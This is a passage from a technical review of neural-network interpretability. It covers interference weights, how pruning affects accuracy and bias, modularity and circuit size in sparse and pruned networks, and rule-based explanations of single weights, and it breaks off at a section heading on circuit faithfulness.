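Even if every neuron had a clear meaning, understanding the network would still require knowing how the neurons affect one another. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) explains why a dense model's weights can be a poor guide to these effects.

Elhage and colleagues' pentagon is a simple example. The network should copy each of five features to its own output, which would take five connections. Because the features pass through only two dimensions, multiplying the weights along the way gives a nonzero number for all 25 feature-output pairs, so a circuit with five useful connections looks like one with 25. The number is 1 for the five intended pairs, about 0.31 for ten others and about −0.81 for the remaining ten.

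A *virtual weight* is the product of the weights on the path from one unit to another. Virtual weights that are useless or harmful are called *interference weights*. In larger toy networks, and apparently in real models, useful weights and interference weights can be the same size, so a reader cannot separate them by ignoring the small ones. When Olah, Turner and Conerly trained two toy networks from different random starts, the useful weights were similar in both but the interference weights were not. They describe their findings as preliminary.

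In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026), Turner, Wu and Batson looked for interference in a real language model, a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million weights trained on English text and code. To avoid relying on the model's neurons, they replaced its MLP block with a *transcoder*, a second model that imitates the block using a few active features from a longer list. They then calculated the virtual weights, about 331 million in total, that connect tokens, positions, features and the scores for each possible next token.

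They judged each virtual weight by two measures:

- *Effectiveness* is how much the weight changes the model's predictions. If a is the weight's contribution to each token's score, and p is the model's probability for each token, effectiveness is half the variance of a under p, averaged over the text.
- *Helpfulness* is how much the loss rises when one removes the weight. It is negative if removing the weight lowers the loss.

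Suppose a virtual weight adds 1 to the score of a token with a probability of 30%. The variance is 0.3 × 0.7 × 1² = 0.21, and the weight's effectiveness in that context is half of that, 0.105. Another weight adds 2 to the score of a token with a probability of 0.01%. It is twice as large, but its effectiveness is only about 0.0002, because the token remains very unlikely.

In one real example, the model reads the piece "IN" in the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" and has to predict "E". The largest virtual weight from "IN" to any next token favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. This weight is about 1,000 times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN", and its small effect is harmful. When the researchers sorted the weights by effectiveness instead of size, "E" moved to second place.

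Removing the least effective 70% of virtual weights raised the loss by only 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. The training loss was about 3.3. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, but helpful and harmful ones were mixed in the middle of the range. A reader can therefore use effectiveness to find many weights to ignore, but not to reliably separate helpful weights from harmful ones among the rest.

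Removing interference left a model that was still too large to read. Removing 70% of the virtual weights left about 99 million, 34 times as many weights as the original model has. Keeping only 1%, or about as many as the original has, badly damaged the model's predictions. In a random sample, nearly half of the virtual weights lowered the loss on average, so even a perfect method for finding harmful ones would leave a large number in place.

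The transcoder may be part of the problem. Korznikov and colleagues tested how well transcoders recover the neurons of their activation-sparse model, where the right answer is known. The average match was 0.71, on a scale where 1 means the same direction, compared with 0.46 for sparse autoencoders. But the weight from "IN" to "utions" connects two tokens directly, without passing through the transcoder, so badly extracted features are not the only cause of interference.

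Interference weakens the claim that dense models are already readable. In Korznikov and colleagues' model, each layer's 8,192 neurons pass information to later layers through only 256 channels, so the virtual weights between neurons probably contain a lot of interference, even though the neurons themselves are clear. Researchers can avoid much of this interference by tracing a model's computation on one prompt at a time, as Arora and colleagues do, because connections between things that never occur together then have no effect. But the resulting explanation may not hold for other prompts.

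Sparse weights have an advantage here. If a neuron writes to two channels and only five later neurons read from them, its direct virtual weights to all other later neurons are exactly zero. This is why Gao and colleagues hope to trace some circuits from the weights alone.

Turner and colleagues suspect that a dense model could turn out to be sparse if researchers described it in different units. Suppose any of 1,000 tokens that end a word can precede any of 1,000 tokens that begin one. Connecting each pair directly takes a million virtual weights. Connecting them through a single unit that represents "the last word has ended" takes only 2,000 connections, one for each token.

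## How test accuracy changes as weights are removed, and which inputs suffer

Experiments support parts of the prediction about pruning that follows from the reuse argument. According to this argument, a limit on connections favours features with many uses, so a network should lose details before general patterns as weights are removed. Its accuracy on new data should hold steady or rise at first, and its later errors should fall mainly on unusual inputs. However, accuracy can fall, recover and fall again as sparsity increases, and the inputs most affected are not always rare.

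### Sparse double descent

He, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Double Descent*, measured the accuracy of image classifiers from no pruning to the removal of almost every weight. They gave 20%, 40% or 80% of the training images wrong labels, which makes overfitting easy to see. They pruned the networks by the lottery-ticket procedure and found four ranges of sparsity:

| Range | Accuracy on training data | Accuracy on new data |
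|---|---|---|
| Light | Same as the dense network | Same as the dense network |
| Critical | Still high, about to fall | Falls, then starts to recover |
| Sweet | Below the dense network | Rises, often well above the dense network |
| Collapsed | Falls sharply | Falls sharply |

In the critical range, pruning makes overfitting worse, in that the network still fits the wrong labels but does worse on new images. This is possibly because a network with barely enough weights has to distort its general patterns to memorise a wrong label, while one with spare weights can make a small local adjustment. Jin and colleagues likewise found that pruned ResNet-20 networks fitted wrong labels slightly better than the dense network until about 90% of the weights were gone.

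With more wrong labels, the critical range starts at lower sparsity, since memorising more labels takes more weights. The sweet range generally moves to higher sparsity. He and colleagues found the same pattern with several ways of retraining, and even when they removed weights at random.

They also restored the missing weights, initialised at zero, to networks in the sweet range and trained them with a small learning rate. The networks soon overfitted severely, so the benefit in this case depended on the connections staying absent. Bartoldson and colleagues, however, found that networks trained on correct labels kept most of the benefit after regaining their filters.

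The double descent is hard to see unless some training labels are wrong. It also mostly disappears if one records a network's best accuracy during training instead of its final accuracy. The warning about moderate pruning therefore applies mainly to networks that train for a long time on partly mislabelled data.

### A theorem about pruning before training

In their analysis of random pruning before training, Yang and colleagues showed that mild pruning can improve generalisation and extreme pruning can ruin it, even when every label is correct. Their network has m neurons for each of K classes, each input has d values, and p is the probability of keeping a connection. With n training examples, and ignoring constant factors, the theorem covers two cases:

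- *Mild pruning:* if p is at least (log d)/m, training reaches any small target loss ε, and the loss on new data is at most Kε + exp(−n²/p).
- *Extreme pruning:* if p is about 1/(Km log d), training still reaches ε, but the loss on new data is at least log K, which is the loss from guessing.

In the mild case, halving p squares the last term of the bound. That term is below 1, so the bound improves.

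Suppose a network has ten classes with 1,000 neurons each. If it keeps 1% of its connections, about ten neurons per class still receive the one input value carrying their class's signal. The chance that a given class has no such neurons is about 0.004%. If the network keeps only one connection in 100,000, the expected number of such neurons across all ten classes is 0.1, so most likely no class has any. When inputs have enough values, the neurons still receive some noise, which the network can memorise.

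Yang and colleagues saw both effects in a simulation with 100 training examples. Removing 30% of the connections noticeably lowered the error on new data. Beyond 50%, that error rose steeply while training accuracy stayed perfect. On real images, a digit classifier pruned before training roughly matched the dense network up to 79% sparsity, but VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 did so only up to 36%.

The theorem explains how test accuracy can fall before training accuracy does, as in He and colleagues' critical range. It does not explain why test accuracy then recovers, and what happens between mild and extreme pruning is still an open problem.

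### Stored examples and stored features

In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) suggest a mechanism for the fall and recovery. They trained toy networks like those of Elhage and colleagues on limited data. Networks trained on few examples stored the individual examples in superposition, while those trained on many stored features instead, and double descent appeared between the two regimes. Examples are well suited to superposition because no two occur together. According to a LessWrong discussion of the paper, Adam Jermyn extended the work and found that networks trained on partly repeated data could store both examples and features.

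A classifier trained with wrong labels might also contain both stored examples and general features. Removing some weights could then crowd the examples into fewer dimensions, where they would interfere more with the features. Removing more weights could erase the examples and leave the features. This is speculative, because Henighan and colleagues varied the amount of data, not the number of weights.

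### Classes and images that change most

Average accuracy can hide large changes for particular inputs. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained 30 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet at each sparsity level, pruning by magnitude during training. They counted the classes whose accuracy changed significantly more or less than the average, and the test images for which the pruned copies' most common prediction differed from the dense copies'. For comparison, they stored the weights of dense networks at lower precision.

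| Compression | Accuracy | Classes affected, of 1,000 | Images affected, of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | – | – |
| 16 bits per weight | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |
| 8 bits per weight (fixed-point) | 76.46% | 119 | 2,093 |
| 30% of weights pruned | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% pruned | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% pruned | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% pruned | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |

Hooker and colleagues' statistical test would flag about 50 of the 1,000 classes by chance, so the effect of 30% pruning is barely distinguishable from chance. The image counts have a similar baseline, because 16-bit storage affects about 2,000 images even though it hardly changes accuracy. At 70% and 90% sparsity, the damage is clearly uneven. Some classes gained relative to the average and others lost, but the average loss was much larger than the average gain.

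Hooker and colleagues conclude that lowering the precision of weights damages classes less unevenly than pruning them, which is true for a given amount of storage. Pruning 70% of the weights affected three times as many classes as 8-bit storage, which takes a quarter of the usual space. At equal accuracy, however, 8-bit storage affected more classes than pruning 30% of the weights.

The affected images were often hard to begin with. Dense networks classified only 39.8% of them correctly, compared with 76.8% of all test images. Hooker and colleagues asked 85 people to describe a sample of 1,230 affected and unaffected images:

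| Property | Affected images | Other images |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or inadequate label | 20.1% | 8.9% |
| Several objects in the picture | 59.2% | 39.5% |
| Requires a fine distinction between similar classes | 43.6% | 8.9% |
| Drawing, sculpture or other abstract form | 5.8% | 3.4% |

The largest difference is in fine distinctions, such as telling a rock crab from a fiddler crab. Pruning therefore seems to blur the boundaries between similar classes rather than make the network forget rare objects. When an image has a wrong label or contains several objects, a changed prediction may not be a mistake.

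### Rare groups

Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020), in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, tested rarity more directly by training ResNet-18 to tell whether celebrities in photographs have blond hair. Blond women make up 14% of the training images and blond men only 0.85%. Removing 95% of the weights lowered overall accuracy from 94.7% to 93.4%. The researchers report relative changes, which give the following error rates:

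| People in the photographs | Mistake | Dense | 95% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond men | Labelled not blond | 62.7% | 67.9% |
| Blond women | Labelled not blond | 19.1% | 26.8% |
| Other men | Labelled blond | 0.93% | 1.39% |
| Other women | Labelled blond | 4.12% | 4.38% |

The error rate rose by about half in the third row, which covers men who are not blond. Hooker and colleagues emphasise this increase and link it to the scarcity of blond men, but non-blond men are common in the data. The error rate for blond men rose by 5 percentage points, less than the 8 points for blond women, though the dense network already missed most blond men, so their error rate had less room to rise. The experiment shows that pruning harms some groups more than others, but it does not show that the rarest group is always harmed most.

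Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, explain why small groups are at risk. If pruning changes the weights by a total distance D, the loss for a group rises by at most about

G × D + ½ × C × D²

where G is the size of the group's gradient and C is the largest curvature of its loss. At the end of training, the gradients for separate groups only have to cancel, just as those for single batches do. If one group supplies 90% of the data and another 10%, the smaller group's average gradient has to be nine times as large. Curvature tends to be high for inputs near the boundary between classes, which would explain why images that require fine distinctions suffer.

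Tran and colleagues tested this on a network that classifies faces by ethnicity. As pruning increased, accuracy held steady or rose for the largest group (42% of the images) but dropped drastically for the smallest (7%). Adding a penalty for differences between groups in gradients and distance from the decision boundary greatly reduced the gap. This supports the explanation, although the formula gives only an upper limit on the damage.

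High sparsity does not always reduce accuracy more on some inputs than on others. In *Bias in Pruned Vision Models*, Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh (2023) trained ResNet-18 to recognise 40 attributes in the same celebrity photographs. They trained for longer than Hooker and colleagues and compared weights across the whole network when deciding which to remove. Accuracy rose from 90.4% for the dense network to 91.3% at 95% sparsity and 91.5% at 99%.

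*Bias amplification* is the degree to which a model exaggerates links between attributes and groups. If women are 80% of the people who wear earrings but 85% of the people a model labels as wearing them, the amplification is 0.05. In the networks tested, it did not increase significantly up to 90–95% sparsity, but it rose for some attributes at higher sparsity. The networks' predictions also became less certain, and their prediction for one attribute became easier to guess from their predictions for the others.

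That last result matters for the claim about general features because a network with few features left may use one feature for several attributes that tend to occur together. Such a feature applies to more cases, but it represents a correlation in the data rather than a more abstract concept.

### Facts and skills in language models

*The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models* (Jin, Clement and colleagues, 2023) compares the effect of pruning on language models' recall of separate facts with its effect on skills that apply to many inputs. It tests OPT and LLaMA models with 13 to 33 billion weights, pruned with SparseGPT without retraining. The table gives the highest sparsity at which average accuracy stayed within 5% of the dense models' accuracy.

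| Task | Highest sparsity |
|---|---|
| Answering trivia questions from memory | 30% |
| Answering other factual questions from memory | 40% |
| Answering questions with a source text in the prompt | 50–60% |
| Giving an invented answer from the prompt instead of the known fact | 70% |
| Learning a new classification rule from 32 examples in the prompt | 60–70% |

The new rules assigned labels to lists of four random numbers, so knowledge of the world could not help. The researchers conjecture that the number of weights needed for facts grows with the number of facts, whereas a smaller set of weights is enough for learning from any prompt. This resembles the reuse argument, but the effect is not specific to sparsity, because dense OPT models of different sizes showed the same pattern. Replacing the 30-billion-weight model with the 13-billion-weight one reduced accuracy on recalled facts by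 more than 5%, while even a 6.7-billion-weight model stayed within 5% of the largest model's accuracy on questions with a source text.

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, removed parts of a model that are unnecessary for most inputs. They wrote each weight matrix as a sum of components, each mapping one direction in a layer's input to one direction in its output. For each component, they estimated the curvature of the loss averaged over many texts. Suppose one component has a curvature of 1 for every text, and another has a curvature of 100 for one memorised text and 0 for 999 others. Their averages are 1 and 0.1, so the second is removed first when components with low average curvature are removed.

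In three layers of OLMo-2 7B, Merullo and colleagues kept only the components that accounted for 60% of the total curvature. The model retained these shares of its original performance:

| Task | Performance retained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with a source text | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |

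Accuracy on common facts, such as a country's largest city, changed by a few points at most, while accuracy on the chief executives of companies, among the rarest facts, fell by 78%. This is strong evidence that widely used parts of a model can survive while narrowly used ones disappear. However, the method does not limit the number of connections. Each component involves many weights, so the edited matrices generally have no more zeros than before.

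Arithmetic does not fit a simple division between rare and common skills, because addition is common but still suffered badly. In one problem, the edited model reproduced every step of the original's reasoning but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues cannot say whether the model had memorised such sums or whether exact calculation relies on easily damaged structure that few other tasks use.

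### Long reasoning and unfamiliar data

The skills that pruned models kept in these experiments mostly require short answers. Pruned models can do much worse when they have to reason at length, as Qwen3-32B did after Wanda pruning removed half of its MLP weights. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time. The finding that pruning harms factual recall before reasoning may therefore not hold for long chains of reasoning.

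Pruning can reduce accuracy more on unfamiliar images than on ordinary ones. Hooker, Courville and colleagues tested their ImageNet networks on images with 16 kinds of added corruption, such as blur, fog and noise. At 90% sparsity, accuracy was lower than the dense network's by a relative 5% on ordinary images, 8% on brightened images and 40% on images with one kind of random noise. Pruning also reduced accuracy disproportionately on a set of unaltered photographs chosen because classifiers often get them wrong, and this effect grew with sparsity.

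These results count against the idea that heavy pruning leaves more general features, but they come from a single pruning method that also reduced ordinary accuracy. A more careful procedure, like that of Iofinova and colleagues, might do better. Jin, Clement and colleagues' models handled one kind of novelty well, as they could still learn made-up rules at 60% sparsity.

### Whether rare features go first

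The prediction that pruning removes rare features first holds best for facts and memorised text in language models. In image classifiers, pruning also reduces accuracy on images near a boundary between classes and images with doubtful labels, and good training can protect rare groups up to high sparsity. All these studies measure errors on inputs rather than the loss of features. A pruned network may misclassify a fiddler crab because it no longer represents the shape of the claws, or because it represents the shape less precisely.

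Even if pruning removes rare features first, the remaining features have not necessarily become more abstract. For example, if a network has one feature for dogs in general and another for a rare breed, deleting the breed feature raises the share of general features without changing the dog feature.

To look for such a change, researchers could train a classifier to distinguish dogs from wolves, foxes and cats, leaving ten dog breeds out of the training data. They would compare a dense network, a pruned copy, a copy trained for just as long without pruning, and a smaller dense network, all equally accurate on the breeds seen in training. They would match each feature in the pruned network with the most similar feature in the dense one, then test both on the ten unseen breeds.

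If pruning had made the dog feature more abstract, it would respond to the new breeds more reliably than the matching feature in the dense network, while still ignoring wolves. The test needs wolves because a feature that had only become less precise would respond to more animals of every kind. If pruning had only removed rare features, the matched features would respond to the new breeds equally well. A network trained with sparse weights from the start should go through the same test, because its features do not come from a dense network and might be different.

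## Whether the parts of sparse networks are fewer, simpler and more widely shared

Researchers have also examined the insides of sparse networks directly, by counting neurons that match a nameable concept, measuring how cleanly the weights divide into groups, and comparing how many parts of the network a decision depends on. On most of these measures, pruned networks are about as hard to interpret as dense ones. Short rules explain a larger share of the weights in weight-sparse models than in dense ones, but these rules are mostly about single tokens.

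### Neurons in pruned networks

If pruning left fewer and more general features, the number of recognisable concepts in a network should change. Jonathan Frankle and David Bau tested this in 2019 with *network dissection*, which compares each neuron's activations with concepts that people have labelled in images. As they pruned ResNet-50, the number of recognisable concepts and the number of neurons that matched a concept stayed about the same until accuracy started to drop.

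*Concept-Monitor* (2023) describes a small exception. In networks pruned by the original lottery-ticket procedure, some neurons detected simple concepts such as colours even when the surviving weights had been reset to their random starting values. Choosing which random weights to keep can therefore create a recognisable feature, at least a simple one.

GoogLeNet, or InceptionV1, is the network in which Olah and colleagues found curve and car detectors. In *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability*, von Rad and Seuffert (2024) pruned it by removing single weights, whole filters or the inputs to filters. They used an automated score to rate how similar the images that strongly activate each unit look. When these images look alike, an observer could predict which new images will activate the unit. The score had almost no correlation with the share of weights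 removed (0.092).

However, the score may be too crude to detect a change. Networks that classified only 0.1% of images correctly, no better than guessing among 1,000 classes, still scored well. A unit that reliably responds to red is predictable even if the network makes no sensible use of it. Units in the final layer scored low, even though each stands for one class and should be among the easiest to predict.

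In *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025) pruned ResNet-18, trained on ten ImageNet classes, by 10% to 70%. Accuracy stayed between 83% and 86%. After 10–20% pruning, the network's *saliency maps*, which mark the pixels that most affect a prediction, concentrated on fewer pixels. More pruning brought no further gain.

They also used CRAFT, which finds recurring patterns in a network's activations, to inspect the parachute class. In the dense network, the main patterns were colourful canopies against a clear sky. These survived light pruning, but from 30% pruning onwards they increasingly mixed with water, folds of fabric and unrelated textures. At 70%, most patterns were mixed or irrelevant, although accuracy had hardly changed. The patterns were judged by eye and for only one class, but if they are typical, heavy pruning can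 reduce the number of features by merging unrelated ones, without making them more general.

Suwal and colleagues found that the saliency maps also became more accurate, judging by how much faster the network's accuracy fell when the pixels they marked were deleted. Zhang found that pruned vision transformers lost confidence faster even when pixels were deleted in random order, which is a reason to doubt this kind of evidence. On a deletion test, a dense model's maps beat a random order by 0.18, but the advantage was 0.14 at 70% sparsity and 0.01 at 90%. Pruning had therefore made the model more fragile and its maps less informative.

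### Dividing a network into groups

A network could also become simpler by splitting into groups of neurons that work largely on their own. In the simulations by Clune and colleagues, a cost on connections had this effect. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, measured how well larger networks, trained by gradient descent, divide into groups. They ignored the signs of the weights and treated their sizes as the strengths of links between neurons. For each group of neurons, they calculated

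strength of links leaving the group / strength of all links attached to its neurons

A link inside the group connects two of its neurons, so it counts twice in the denominator. If the links inside a group have a total strength of 3 and those leaving it a total of 2, the result is 2/(6 + 2) = 0.25. The *normalised cut* is the sum of these results over all groups, and a lower cut means the groups are more separate. Finding the best division exactly is impractical for a large network, so the researchers used an approximate method called spectral clustering to form 12 groups.

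Any network with many missing weights is easier to divide. To allow for this, Filan and colleagues made 50 copies of each network with the weights randomly shuffled within each layer, then checked whether the original had a lower cut than all of them. The table gives average results after pruning to 90% sparsity.

| Network and data | Training | Cut | Cut of shuffled copies | Networks that beat all their copies |
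|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, digits | Ordinary | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| Fully connected, digits | Dropout | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| Fully connected, digits | L1 penalty | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 |
| Small convolutional, digits | Ordinary | 10.46 | 10.03 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 8.13 | 3.60 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | Dropout | 6.34 | 7.98 | 5 of 5 |

Pruning thus produced more grouping than expected by chance in some networks but not in others. An L1 penalty, which also favours few connections, left networks much harder to divide into groups than their shuffled copies. Pruning was not always necessary for grouping, since pretrained dense ImageNet classifiers also divided better than nearly all their shuffled copies.

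Even the fully connected networks were far from modular. Before training, about 86% of the link strength attached to an average group led out of it, and after ordinary training and pruning, 74% still did. An earlier version of the work, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), calls the trained networks "rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

The task also matters. Filan and colleagues placed two digits side by side in each image. When the answer depended on the sum of two different digits, the cut of pruned networks was 0.72 below that of their shuffled copies. When both halves showed the same digit, the difference was 0.11. This fits the idea that networks divide when a task has separable parts.

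Memorising can also produce clear groups in a network's weights. Filan and colleagues trained networks on 3,000 images of random noise with random labels, which contain no general pattern. All ten networks trained without dropout memorised the labels, and after pruning all ten had lower cuts than their shuffled copies. Networks that failed to learn a larger set of random images did not have lower cuts. Clear groups are therefore a sign that a network has learned something, but not that it has learned general features.

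The groups may not have distinct functions either. Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, compared them with random groups of the same size in the same layer. They measured how much performance fell when each group was removed, and tested whether its neurons responded to the same features of an image. The groups were more likely than random ones to be especially important to performance, but not always more important on average. Their neurons tended to respond to the same features, but not to the same class of object.

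### A pruned vision transformer at several levels

Zhang asked whether networks whose weights form cleaner groups also make simpler decisions. The experiment removed 70% or 90% of the weights from DeiT-III, a transformer that classifies ImageNet photographs, mainly using the pruning method Wanda. Zhang then briefly retrained the pruned networks on either the correct labels or the dense model's outputs. As a control, Zhang retrained an unpruned copy on the labels in the same way, because retraining changes a network even without pruning.

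Zhang measured how well the neurons that matter most for a class distinguish it from other classes, on a scale from 0.5 (chance) to 1. The score fell from 0.853 for the dense model to 0.791 after 70% pruning, but this drop can't simply be attributed to pruning, because retraining the dense model without pruning lowered the score to 0.773.

Zhang searched for the smallest circuit that reproduces the model's decision on whether an image belongs to a given class. The search used learned masks, like those of Gao and colleagues, to select from 74,160 nodes, and it replaced everything outside the circuit with averages. It also stopped LayerNorm from amplifying the remaining nodes, because that amplification would have made the pruned models' circuits look smaller.

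A circuit can also be small because it reproduces its model poorly, so Zhang compared circuits that agreed equally well with their models. The measure of agreement was Cohen's κ:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose a model assigns 20 of 100 images to a class. A circuit that never chooses the class agrees with the model on 80 images, but its κ is 0. For each class, Zhang took the lowest κ that any model's circuit reached and trimmed the other circuits as far as possible while keeping them at that level. These levels averaged 0.69 across the classes.

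The table gives results for models pruned with Wanda and retrained on labels. The *modularity gap* is the average cut of shuffled copies minus the model's own cut, so a larger gap means more clearly separated groups. The last column is the number of nodes that appear in at least 90% of the class circuits, divided by the average circuit size.

| Model | Accuracy | Modularity gap | Circuit size (share of all nodes) | Shared nodes relative to circuit size |
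|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 83.7% | 0.27 | 15.0% | 0.177 |
| 70% pruned | 80.4% | 0.54 | 15.8% | 0.184 |
| 90% pruned | 61.5% | 1.03 | 15.8% | 0.197 |

Pruning made the weights much more modular, but it did not make the circuits smaller. Across the four models pruned with Wanda, circuits had about 420 to 620 more nodes than the dense model's 11,100, an increase of 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points. Retraining without pruning accounted for only part of the increase. In a separate comparison at higher agreement, retraining alone added 0.24 percentage points, and pruning to 70% sparsity added another 0.58. Magnitude pruning enlarged the circuits more than Wanda did. No variation of the method clearly reduced circuit size, though in one variation the difference disappeared at 90% sparsity.

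The pruned circuits contain far fewer weights, about a ninth as many at 90% sparsity, but the whole model shrank by a similar proportion. Circuits hold 22.8% of the weights in the dense model and 24–25% of the remaining weights in the pruned models. Most of the additional modularity also comes from which weights were removed. When Zhang shuffled only the surviving weights and left the pruned positions empty, the modularity gap at 70% sparsity fell from 0.54 to 0.33.

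Zhang considers a network simpler when the circuits for different classes share less, because a reader could then study each class separately. The reuse argument implies that pruning should increase sharing. At 70% sparsity, sharing relative to circuit size hardly changed. At 90% it was about 11% higher, which is consistent with the reuse argument, but the increase is small and accompanied a loss of 22 percentage points in accuracy. Circuits for related classes, such as two kinds of mammal, overlapped more than those for unrelated classes, and pruning did not change that difference.

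### Restoring the missing weights

These comparisons mean little unless the circuits contain what the model really depends on. Zhang tested this by undoing part of the pruning:

1. Remove 70% of the dense model's weights at once, without retraining, so that any damage comes from the missing weights.
2. For one class, restore removed weights whose two ends both lie in that class's circuit from the dense model.
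3. Measure how much of the lost probability for the correct class returns, on a logarithmic scale.
4. Start again from the pruned model and restore the same number of weights elsewhere.

Restoring weights in a class's own circuit undid 93% of the damage from Wanda and 81% of the damage from magnitude pruning, summed over 100 classes. This took about 4% of the weights in the model's main layers. Restoring as many weights in other classes' circuits or among random nodes undid at most 42%. In a stricter comparison for Wanda, Zhang matched the restored weights by layer and by pruning score. Restoring weights inside the circuit then undid 94% of the damage, compared with 8% for weights outside it.

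Pruning reduced the model's accuracy most on the American alligator class, from 92% to 48%, and restoring the weights in that class's circuit brought accuracy back to 92%. Classes with larger circuits in the dense model tended to lose more accuracy from heavy pruning, so the number of parts a decision depends on may help to explain which classes lose the most.

The test is evidence that the dense model's circuits indicate what each class needs. Zhang did not run it on the pruned models' circuits, so there is less evidence that those do too.

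### Explaining single weights in weight-sparse models

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim studied models trained with sparse weights, and asked whether a single weight can have one explanation that holds for all kinds of text. Their method has four steps:

1. Set the weight to zero and record where in a text the model's predictions change most.
2. Give those passages to a language model, which writes up to 100 candidate rules for when the weight matters. Each rule is a short piece of code, for example "the current token is a digit".
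3. Test each rule by keeping the weight only where the rule applies, then only where it does not.
4. Test the best rule again on new text.

If removing the weight everywhere raises the loss by Δ, then

recovery = 1 − (rise in loss when the weight is kept only where the rule applies) / Δ

The *inverse* is the same calculation with the weight kept only where the rule does not apply. A good rule has a recovery near 1 and an inverse near 0, and its score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse. The rule must also apply to at most half of all tokens, because a rule that always applies would have a recovery of 1 without explaining anything.

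Removing one weight in Gao and colleagues' Python model raised the loss by 0.00042. Tokens matching the rule "the current token is *import* or *from*" accounted for 100% of that increase and all other tokens for 0%, so the weight matters almost only at those two words.

A weight counts as explained if its rule scores at least 0.75. The strictest test, called robust, requires the average score over ten new texts to reach 0.75 and to stand out clearly from random variation. The table gives the share of nonzero weights that passed. The two models trained on simple stories have the same architecture and come from *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*.

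| Model | Same text | New text | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The fairest comparison is between the two story models. The sparse one has more than six times the other's share of robustly explained weights. The exact percentages are less certain, because using a different language model to write the rules changed the pass rates by up to 30 percentage points, though the order of the four models stayed the same.

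Part of the gap arises because removing a weight from a sparse model often has a clearly measurable effect, whereas in the dense models most effects are tiny and the scores depend heavily on which text the researchers used. The dense story model also has roughly 50 times as many nonzero weights. If the sampled rates hold throughout, it contains about eight times as many explained weights as the sparse model, but also more than 50 times as many unexplained ones.

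The rules are simple, and few are abstract. Most depend only on the current token, some depend on a neighbouring one, and hardly any depend on tokens more than two or three positions away. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found none that track a state such as "inside an open string", although Gao and colleagues' circuit for quotation marks does track this state. Short code rules cannot easily express such states or the meaning of a passage, so the method would miss some abstract roles. The method also identifies when a weight matters, but not what the weight computes.

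One neuron in the Python model responds to numbers and is more general than most of its nine input weights. Some of these weights matter for one-digit numbers and others for two-digit or three-digit numbers, and the neuron combines these cases.

### Why the two kinds of model differ

Gao and colleagues found circuits about 16 times smaller in sparse models, while Zhang found slightly larger ones in pruned models. Several differences between the experiments could explain the conflicting results.

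Zhang suggests that it matters when connections are limited. Training under a limit can organise a computation around few connections, whereas Wanda and magnitude pruning remove weights without regard to which classes they serve. Rewriting a trained language model's weights as products of sparse matrices, which creates new units, also produces smaller circuits. This suggests that sparsity may have to change the units, and not just the connections between existing ones.

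Gao and colleagues count edges, while Zhang counts nodes. Zhang's circuits shrink too when measured in weights, so the contrast would probably be smaller if both studies had used the same unit.

The models also differ greatly in sparsity. At 90% sparsity, a typical neuron in Zhang's transformer still has about 77 inputs, while neurons in Gao and colleagues' models, where up to 99.9% of weights are zero, have a few dozen connections or fewer. Pruning DeiT-III that far would probably destroy its accuracy, which had already fallen by 22 points at 90%.

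Finally, recognising an alligator may need more parts than choosing the quotation mark that closes a string. An alligator can appear in any pose, light or surroundings, while the correct closing mark depends on one earlier token, the opening mark. A vision model may therefore have no small circuit for recognising a class, however it was trained.

An experiment could separate these causes by training the same vision transformer in three ways: with sparse weights from the start, densely and then pruned to the same sparsity, and densely for just as long without pruning. Zhang proposes the first as a test of the timing explanation. Researchers would run this comparison at 90% and 99% sparsity, widen the sparse networks where necessary to match accuracy, and count the nodes and edges in circuits that agree equally well with their models. They would then repeat the experiment with a language model.

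If training under a sparsity constraint matters most, a network trained that way should have fewer nodes per circuit than a pruned network of the same width, sparsity and accuracy. If the degree of sparsity matters more, both networks should have fewer nodes per circuit at 99% sparsity than at 90%. A difference in the number of edges but not nodes would suggest that the result depends on how circuit size is counted. A difference on text but not images would suggest that it depends on the task.

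Even this experiment would not measure abstraction. A neuron that only detects a colour can be easy to interpret, a network that has memorised noise can divide into clear groups, and a weight that matters only at the word "import" can be explained perfectly. Sharing between circuits is a closer measure, but a node that nearly every class uses may do routine work, such as keeping activations at a usable scale, rather than represent a general concept. Measuring abstraction would require a test on unfamiliar examples, like the one with unseen dog breeds, and none of these studies included one.

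## Whether small circuits show what the model computes

A small circuit helps people understand a model only if the model relies on it. Searching for the fewest nodes that still give the right answers, as Gao and colleagues do, does not guarantee that the model relies on those nodes.

### Sufficient, necessary and faithful

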